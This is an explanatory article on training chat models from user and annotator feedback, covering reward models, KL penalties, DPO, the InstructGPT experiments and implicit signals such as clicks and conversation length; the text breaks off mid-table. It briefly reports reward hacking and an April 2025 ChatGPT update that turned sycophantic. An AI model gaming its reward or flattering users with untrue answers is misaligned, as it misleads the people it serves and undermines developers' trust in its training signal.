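# Reinforcement learning from user feedback: how it teaches chat models to follow user intent, and which gaps in training data it can close

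## From predicting text to following a user's intent

Reinforcement learning from user feedback adjusts chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Meta AI, based on users' reactions. A reaction can be a thumbs-up, a heart, a rephrased question or a return visit the next day. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters supply the judgements, and the two use nearly all the same techniques. Developers apply either one late in training, when the model can already write fluently on almost any subject.

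That fluency comes from pretraining. A language model takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large corpus, much of it web pages, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the main corpus held about 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the pretrained model into an assistant that follows user intent. User intent is what a person wants from a request, including what they leave unsaid, such as the wish that the answer be true.

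### Why a text predictor does not reliably answer

In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave an example of how GPT-3, the company's 2020 pretrained model, can miss a user's intent. When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, it may instead produce similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Leike said GPT-3 completes a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. Such a request could easily appear in a list of similar ones, and more requests would then be a good prediction.

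*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper on the InstructGPT models, shows the same thing with a question about code. When asked what a certain list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no answer, as an exam paper would. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the problem, and they note that GPT-3 does answer the question about half the time, so the problem is reliability. The model assigns probability to the many ways a document containing the user's words might continue, and a helpful reply is only one of them.

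A pretrained model often already contains the knowledge a user wants. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two models the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which is only pretrained, answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

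Users of the early models worked around this by writing prompts in which an answer was the most likely continuation, for instance by putting a few worked question-and-answer pairs before their own question. Users had to do this work themselves, and it didn't solve a second problem. A model that predicts human text well reproduces the range of what people write, but a user usually wants something from the better end of that range. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to state the misconception as fact in half of its replies on the subject.

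### Imitating good answers

Post-training normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict the next token, as in pretraining, but each example now consists of a request and a good reply. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers to some 13,000 prompts, which came partly from OpenAI's customers and partly from the contractors themselves. Later datasets are much larger and rely on machine-written text. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used about a million examples, most of them synthetic.

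SFT teaches the model the form of a conversation, but it has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to produce a good answer for every example, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write one. Second, SFT doesn't teach the model what to avoid. Each update raises the probability of each token in the example answer, but never marks another whole answer as worse.

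### Turning comparisons into a score

The next step therefore collects comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt, people say which they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

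$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores split the vote evenly. With a one-point lead, the higher-scoring answer wins about 73% of judgements, and with a three-point lead about 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner, $y_l$ the loser and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a score difference into a probability.

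Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having each contractor rank between four and nine answers at once. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. They set it so that the contractors' own written answers scored 0 on average.

A single hidden score is a strong assumption because it treats disagreement between raters as noise, when they may want different things from the same reply. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so the score averages over a good deal of disagreement. The reward model also only approximates the choices people would make. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) warns that a model trained against a reward model can find and exploit its errors. This is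 reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

### Raising the score without losing the model

Reinforcement learning is the last step of the classic recipe. The model under training, now called the policy, is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers to a prompt. It writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which updates the policy in many small, bounded steps. In the simplest setup, each episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one score.

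This procedure goes wrong even with a perfect reward if it maximises only the average reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy then puts all its probability on the single top-scoring text, or on the few texts that tie for the top. They call this distribution collapse, and report that researchers have seen a version of it in tasks including translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation, where output became less fluent and more repetitive.

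The standard remedy is a charge for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance, and the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

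The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the starting model. Besides variety, Rafailov and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. The reward model learned from answers like those of the starting model, so its scores are reliable only for similar answers.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

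Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is proportional to the starting model's probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Writing $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and moving it inside the sum turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so $\pi = \pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

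To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose someone asks, "Can I freeze cooked rice?" and the starting model has only three possible replies. Reply A is a list of similar questions, as might follow on a webpage. Reply B is a long passage on food safety that answers the question only at the end. Reply C is "Yes. Cool it quickly, freeze it the same day and reheat it until it steams." The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

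| Reply | Starting probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | Final, β = 1 | Final, β = 3 | Final, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, similar questions | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| B, long passage | 0.25 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C, direct answer | 0.05 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.89 |

At $\beta = 1$, the products in the middle column sum to 2.38, and dividing each by that sum gives the final probabilities. Reply C rises from 5% to become the most likely of the three, but the useless reply A still appears 29% of the time because the starting model favoured it so heavily. A stronger penalty ($\beta = 3$) keeps A the most likely, while a weaker one ($\beta = 0.5$) gives C nearly all the probability.

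The arithmetic also shows why the penalty prevents collapse. If the model stays as it was, its average reward is 0.40 and its penalty is zero. If it always gives reply C, its reward is 3, but its penalty is $\log 20$, also about 3, which leaves almost nothing. The mixture in the table has an average reward of 1.55 and a penalty of 0.68, which leaves 0.87, the highest total possible.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior, and the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence. The algebra doesn't depend on where the reward comes from. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) makes this point for human preferences and for rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is right. The same reasoning applies to user feedback such as hearts and thumbs.

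Real training only approaches the target this formula describes. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible answers, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities of actual training runs. Some reinforcement learning also omits the KL penalty, as *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* notes of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage, which uses checkable rewards.

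### The shortcut: direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), turns the solution around and solves it for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z$ cancels. What remains contains nothing but the policy and the starting model, and developers can train the policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers by minimising

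$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In words, training raises the winner's probability relative to the starting model and lowers the loser's, most strongly where the current ranking is wrong.

DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons without generating new answers, so it takes little compute, but the compared answers may come from an older or different model (off-policy data) rather than the one being trained (on-policy data). The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by later standards, but DPO still spread widely from late 2023. Lambert, who trained some of the models that made it popular, still judges that full reinforcement learning has prevailed wherever developers can afford the infrastructure. He describes three kinds of training in current practice: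 SFT, preference training by RLHF or DPO, and reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Developers now often run them in many rounds.

### Who does the judging

So far the judgements have come from annotators, whom a developer pays to compare or rate answers under written guidelines. This lets the developer choose the prompts, ask for a ranking of several answers, and tell annotators to put truthfulness before politeness. But the annotator did not ask the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor, who had only the text of the prompt, could misread what the user intended. Their contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, working from instructions that OpenAI's researchers wrote. The researchers say the result reflects the preferences of those contractors and of themselves, not "human values" in general.

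User feedback comes from the people who use a product. It can be explicit, like a thumbs-up or a heart on a reply, or implicit, when a developer infers whether the reply worked from what the user does, such as rephrasing a request, editing the text or coming back the next day. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that annotators cannot represent users once a product reaches millions of people with different goals and values. They therefore propose a method that builds a reward from users' reactions.

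Unlike annotators, users know what they wanted, but they typically see one reply rather than several side by side, don't have to react, and may not be able to tell whether a confident answer is correct. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as sparse, usually just a yes or no, and occasionally hostile. In practice, companies combine it with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains with many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and how an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model had become noticeably sycophantic, telling users what pleased them even when it was untrue or against their interests.

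### Five gaps between training and use

User feedback is attractive because it comes from the setting where the model is used, while the data that shaped the model came from elsewhere. Any systematic difference between the training data and the data seen in use is a distribution gap. Five such gaps matter here. This reference uses its own names for them, since researchers more often speak of distribution shift in general.

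The Moon landing example illustrates the *task gap*, which is that web text mostly doesn't consist of answers to requests. If a person types "write a polite note asking my neighbour to move his car", a model fresh from pretraining may treat the request as an item in a list and add three more awkward situations. Supervised fine-tuning directly targets this gap.

The *prompt gap* is the difference between the prompts in the training set and those that users send. The training set may be full of tidy questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?", while the user pastes in half an email with typos and adds "make this less angry". Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of research tasks, FLAN and T0. Their raters scored both models below one fine-tuned on some 13,000 of OpenAI's own prompts. Classification and question answering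 are common in research collections because they are easy to score automatically, but they made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test prompts came from the same source as OpenAI's training prompts, which favoured its models, but the advantage of training on prompts like those users send is more or less what the comparison tests.

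Later work found the same mismatch in benchmarks. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) compared them with 94,145 samples of conversations that users had shared online, and *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks emphasize looking up facts, while users want practical, structured explanations. One remedy is to train on real prompts. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), 302,406 of the roughly 2.1 million examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models.

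Real prompts only help if they resemble those of the people who will use the model. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) sorted WildChat by date, place and type of user, such as early adopters who wrote rarely and later users who wrote a lot. In each of 192 settings, they compared two copies of the same base model, one fine-tuned on prompts from the same slice of the data as the test prompts and the other on prompts from a different slice. GPT-4o picked the better answer. The mismatched copy lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the slices were different groups of users. The models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters and were trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-4o rather than people judged the answers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a large commercial system.

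*Drift* is change in use after training ends. A model can fit its users worse over time because new people arrive or existing users find new things to ask. In an example from Seegmiller and Preum's data, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on prompts up to month 3 lost 53% of comparisons on month 7 prompts, and won about 30%, against a copy trained on everything up to month 7. OpenAI describes a shift of this kind in its account of the April 2025 update, saying that people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much even a year before.

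The *judge gap* is the difference between the people who rate answers in training and the people who use them. An annotator told to value completeness may favour four careful paragraphs on which batteries a smoke alarm takes, when the person standing on a chair under the alarm wants two words. Ouyang and colleagues raise a further complication with business customers. A company that builds a product on the model may want people to spend as long as possible on its platform, and those people may not want to.

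The *knowledge gap* appears when users ask about something the training text lacked, such as a local clinic's opening hours this week or a product released last month. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that feedback can fill this gap. The company described InstructGPT's post-training, which used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, as a way to "unlock" abilities GPT-3 already had, and said it had limited capacity to teach new ones.

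Lambert once held a similar view of post-training and compared it to tuning a racing car around a fixed chassis. He now thinks that view fits only lighter recipes, since reinforcement learning on checkable rewards takes a growing share of compute and can build long chains of reasoning. That exception applies to skills a model can practise against a checker. A thumbs-down on an answer with the wrong opening hours does not supply the right ones, and the formula for the optimal policy can only reweight answers that already have some probability under the starting model.

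## Learning intent from annotators' rankings

Before 2022, researchers had mostly used human feedback to train language models on one kind of task at a time, such as summarising text. With InstructGPT, OpenAI applied it to the wide range of requests its customers typed. Customers wrote most of the prompts but hired contractors judged the responses, which explains much of what the experiment could and couldn't fix.

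### The raters

Ouyang and colleagues recruited roughly 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, using a screening test. The test measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which passages were sensitive and on how to rank answers. The researchers also graded candidates' own replies to delicate prompts and asked them which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognise. The rough pass mark was 75% agreement and 6 out of 7 for the replies. The test selected people who were good at spotting offensive text, as OpenAI intended, but it also favoured people who already judged answers the way its researchers did.

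Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and about nine in ten had a university degree.

Contractors scored each answer to a prompt from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, and then ranked all the answers. For the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation it reversed the order, explaining that truthfulness and harmlessness were what it really cared about. In borderline cases during the evaluation, contractors in effect had to imagine being the user, deciding which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

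### Where the prompts came from

Customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had few to train on, and contractors wrote the first batch. Some prompts were tasks they made up, some were an instruction followed by several worked examples, and others were based on the uses companies had described when they applied for access. OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT on this material by supervised fine-tuning and released it in beta in early 2021.

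Customers then typed real instructions into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, where a notice warned them that the company could train on their prompts. These prompts made up most of the later data. The researchers used at most about 200 per customer, removed near-duplicates and personal information, and tested only on customers whose prompts they hadn't used in training.

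| Training set | What contractors supplied | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Reward model | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing (the reward model scores the answers) | 0 | 31,144 |

Customers wrote 11% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 80% of those for the reward model and all of those for reinforcement learning. The sequence shows that what people ask depends on what the model can do. OpenAI could collect realistic instructions only after releasing a model that could follow them.

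### What the raters preferred

Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. GPT-3 did better when given a few worked examples before the prompt to get it to follow instructions, but InstructGPT still won 71% of comparisons. This version of GPT-3 was a reasonably strong baseline, because two of the researchers had competed to write the examples, spending an hour each, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

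More surprisingly, the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when each was compared with the same third model. A model more than 100 times smaller can hardly have contained more knowledge, so its advantage must have come from responding to the request. Much of what people disliked in GPT-3 was therefore the task gap, and closing it took far less compute than pretraining.

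InstructGPT was also more accurate than GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should draw only on text in the prompt, such as summarization, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic language than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about the same amount with no such request, and far more when asked to be toxic. It did not improve significantly on two benchmarks of social bias. The researchers say that perhaps the greatest limitation of their models is that they follow harmful instructions.

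The KL penalty mattered as much in practice as the theory suggests. Contractors gave poor scores to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with $\beta = 2$. The best values of $\beta$ were around 0.01 to 0.02. These values depend on the scale of the reward, so they can't be compared with the $\beta$ in the rice example.

### Did the model just learn its own raters' tastes?

The main figures come from the same contractors whose rankings trained the reward model. To check whether the model had overfit to their preferences, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same two companies, who took no screening test and produced no training data. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often (77% of the time versus 73%).

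A second test split the original contractors into five groups. The researchers trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of contractors whose rankings they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the others. Two contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have.

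The three-point drop is small, but both tests drew their raters from one population. The new raters were freelancers from the same suppliers, paid for the same kind of work. The tests show that the learned preferences aren't specific to 40 particular people, but they are much weaker evidence about the preferences of a customer, who knows why she asked the question.

The test prompts were another possible source of bias, because customers had written them for earlier InstructGPT models. The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts customers had sent to GPT-3, which often read like the opening of a document. The results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

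### What the comparison with public datasets isolates

InstructGPT also beat the two models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on the public collections FLAN and T0, winning 78% and 79% of direct comparisons. Those figures reflect both InstructGPT's different training data and its reinforcement learning. Comparing the FLAN and T0 models with OpenAI's supervised baseline better isolates the effect of the data, because none of the three had any reinforcement learning. Against that baseline, the T0 model won about 27% of comparisons and the FLAN model about 30%. More data of the same sort would probably not have helped, since the FLAN model's reward score levelled off after about 400,000 of its million examples.

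Customers' prompts made up only 11% of the baseline's training data, so they may not explain its lead. The comparison doesn't show whether customers' real prompts are more useful for training than good imitations written by contractors. The researchers suggest combining their data with the public collections to train models that can follow the widest range of instructions.

There were also signs that InstructGPT had learned to answer requests in general. About 96% of the training data was in English, but when asked in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 replied with three more story ideas. InstructGPT could also answer questions about code, which was rare in the training data. But the researchers chose these examples by hand and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded, and they note that it often replied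 in English to requests in other languages.

### The loss on benchmarks and the repair

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some things GPT-3 did well. The researchers call this loss of ability in return for better behaviour an alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when prompted without worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
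|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, passages that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible next sentence | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the repair. During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept feeding the model text from GPT-3's pretraining corpus and rewarded it for predicting that text, as in pretraining. The objective gains a third term:

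$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

They set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every episode of reinforcement learning. Contractors liked the resulting models about as much. "InstructGPT" normally refers to this version.

The repair more than recovered the loss on HellaSwag. It recovered over three quarters of the loss on SQuADv2 and about two thirds on translation, but little on DROP, where most of the loss had already happened during supervised fine-tuning. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the repaired model came close to GPT-3 on DROP as well.

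The researchers tried a simpler fix, a stronger KL penalty, on their smallest model. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the performance losses remained, and the reward fell sharply. The losses probably remained because the penalty only measures how far the model has moved on customers' prompts, which contain few passages like those in DROP, so it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model handles other text.

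The researchers warn that mixing in pretraining text can also bring back unwanted behaviour that the text contains, and the smallest model's results on TruthfulQA illustrate the risk. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, the model gave truthful answers 55% of the time after reinforcement learning alone, but 30% of the time when pretraining text was mixed in, about the same as GPT-3 of that size. At 175 billion parameters the difference was much smaller, 76% without pretraining text and 71% with it.

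### Why the judge gap stays open

InstructGPT narrowed the task gap because contractors ranked answers above replies that merely continued the prompt, such as a list of similar questions. It narrowed the prompt gap because its reinforcement learning used only prompts that customers had sent. However, those prompts came from people trying the model out in the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues didn't use data from customers' live products, so the training data represents users of those products only indirectly.

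Contractors did the judging, so they had to infer the intent behind each prompt and skip those where the task was very unclear. They marked about 8% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, but they could still misread the others.

Two of InstructGPT's remaining faults seem to have different sources, one in the training prompts and the other in the annotators' rankings. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers attribute this to the training prompts, few of which contained a false premise. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed possibilities. The researchers suspect that this fault came from their own guidelines, which told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. Contractors may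 therefore have favoured hedged answers, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, more prompts from customers would not have fixed the problem.

According to the paper, the model learned the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who wrote their guidelines, and the customers whose prompts influenced which requests it was trained on. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the list was skewed towards people they knew. The researchers note that the contractors judged answers as paid work and couldn't see where an answer would appear. They doubt that any single model could suit everyone, and propose models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups.

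### How far do annotators and users disagree?

Measuring the judge gap directly would require the person who asked a question and a hired rater to judge the same answers. Several studies since 2024 have approximated this in different ways.

In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), annotators read a description of a person and guessed how that person would respond in particular situations. Their guesses often differed from the person's own answers, which the study treated as the truth. Language models did about as well as the annotators. OpenAI's contractors usually had only the prompt, without a description of the user, so the result probably overstates the accuracy of ordinary annotation. But guessing a stranger's opinion is harder than telling whether an email is polite, so the finding may not hold for simple requests.

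Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked annotators to judge answers tailored to other people. Language models inferred facts about real users from public conversations, such as "user is a Java developer", then wrote a generic answer and a tailored one to the same prompt. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the tailored answers as no better than the generic ones. They agreed modestly with each other, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

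For comparison, the 73% agreement among OpenAI's contractors corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, if chance alone would give 50%. The two studies used different rating scales, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that outsiders agree less when the right answer depends on who is asking. Reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on their annotators' ratings reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with those ratings. The users themselves never rated anything, so the study couldn't measure how often the annotators misjudged them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ideally users should do the judging themselves.

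Users' own preferences are not perfectly consistent either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose which of two answers they would prefer to receive. Ten of them returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The researchers left these weaker preferences out of their tests. Ten people is a tiny sample, but if users contradict themselves this often, an annotator who disagrees with a user may only be disagreeing with what that user happened to prefer that day, and a fair measurement would have to subtract this.

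These studies support the idea that there is a judge gap, most clearly for personal matters, but none measures its size for ordinary chat requests. Han and colleagues' claim that annotators can't stand in for users is plausible but not yet backed by direct measurement.

### Rankings as one signal among several

Developers still collect rankings much as OpenAI did. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes an open dataset in which hired annotators compare answers from 17 models. The prompts come from WildChat and ShareGPT, another collection of people's conversations with chatbots. Three to five annotators judge each pair, whereas at OpenAI a single contractor judged most comparisons. Extra annotators reduce the effect of one person's carelessness or odd taste, but they don't narrow the judge gap, because people who don't know the user can all misread the same request.

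Annotators are better placed than users to check facts. The guidelines for this dataset encouraged them to check claims on the internet and banned them from using language models for help. If a chatbot gives a wrong answer about a drug interaction, the user may well thank it, but a paid annotator with time to look it up can catch the mistake.

Some developers replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper, but Zhang and colleagues found reasons for caution, at least for tailored answers. Every model judge they tested gave higher ratings than the human annotators did. Several open-weight models also rated answers higher when they mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions had almost no effect on the human ratings.

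Large products now use reward models built on rankings alongside other rewards. OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update describes such a mixture, but the Meta AI experiments are more explicit about the proportions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward with a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward with a weight of 0.3, both based on annotators' comparisons. The reward based on users' hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, so even at its highest, annotators' judgements had more than three times the weight of users' reactions.

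Each reward also had its own set of prompts. The helpfulness reward scored answers to prompts from both annotators and real Meta AI users. For that part of the training, Meta kept OpenAI's 2022 arrangement, in which users wrote some of the prompts and a model of annotators' preferences scored the answers.

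## Turning sparse user reactions into a reward

Most users of a chat product never rate an answer, so the logs record only what they did next. To train on these logs, a developer has to decide what each action means and how to treat the answers that drew no reaction.

### Thumbs, stars and the regenerate button

Explicit ratings are the easiest signals to interpret but the scarcest, because users have to stop and click. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez et al., 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and evidence that asking for ratings too often can make users less satisfied.

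The ratings users do give are mostly high. Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters, asks users to rate 5% of responses from one to four stars. In the company's paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) report that 84% of ratings were four stars and fewer than 2% were one star.

Star ratings can also reflect something other than the quality of the text. eBay ran into this problem with its automatic translations of product titles. Shoppers on its Spanish site could hover over a title to see the English original, then rate the translation from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) examined 148,000 of these ratings, covering about 69,000 titles, half of which had five stars.

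When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the same titles, their average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (−0.05, where 1 would mean the same ranking). Shoppers gave one title for bean seeds a single star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. The experts barely agreed with one another, so titles that string keywords together may be hard to rate. The researchers also couldn't rule out that shoppers were rating the product, its photo or the whole purchase, or clicking one star out of mischief. A model trying to predict the stars from the original title and its translation reached a correlation of only 0.12, while the same design reached 0.88 when predicting an automatic translation score. Training the translation system on the stars did not significantly improve it.

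Pressing the regenerate button, which asks the chatbot for a different response, is a more specific sign of dissatisfaction, but a user writing a story with a Chai character may press it just to see how else the scene could go.

### Clicks, copies and edits

Kreutzer and colleagues had more success with a signal that didn't require shoppers to rate anything. When someone searched eBay in Spanish, the company translated the query into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. A click on a title showed interest in the product, not necessarily approval of the translation. The researchers therefore set the reward to the share of the title's words that also appeared in the shopper's query. If a shopper typed "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), a title containing "candado" earned more than one containing "cerradura", another word for a lock.

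The researchers kept 15% of the logged clicks, about 164,000, and discarded those where a faulty query translation or a poor search result could have made the click misleading. The feedback was off-policy, meaning it concerned the output of an older system. Because they trained on it offline, no shopper saw an untested translation. The new translations improved both on the search task and on BLEU, a standard score for similarity to a reference translation. The clicks helped because the shopper had already said what she wanted, so the researchers could check the title against that.

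Chat products rarely have an equivalent. Chang and colleagues note that users seldom click the links in a chatbot's answers and that it's unclear what such a click would mean.

Copying an answer comes closer to showing approval, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that how often people copy depends on the task. People copy good answers to factual questions into their notes, but rarely copy a reply in open conversation, however much they like it. The paper gives no figures for how often users copy. Users may also copy an answer because it is wrong, for instance when a programmer pastes faulty code into a message to ask a colleague what is wrong with it.

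Edits carry more information than copies because they show what the user wanted instead. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work that improved models by learning from edits. But people make edits only where they work directly on the model's text, as in an email draft or a code editor. A user may also rewrite a draft because she has changed her mind about what to say. Users' follow-up messages also provide feedback, but a developer has to interpret their wording.

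### Conversation length and return visits

Every conversation has a length, so this signal is never missing. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a chatbot learns from conversation length, using 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, Meta's public research chatbot. They labelled each reply automatically based on what the user did next. Separate labels recorded whether the user answered, whether the answer had at least 20 words, and whether it sounded positive or joyful.

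The researchers trained a small model to predict each label, then had BlenderBot generate 20 candidate replies and kept the one with the highest predicted score. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 flagged controversial and unfriendly replies.

| Signal used to choose replies | Lead over ordinary replies (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
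| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
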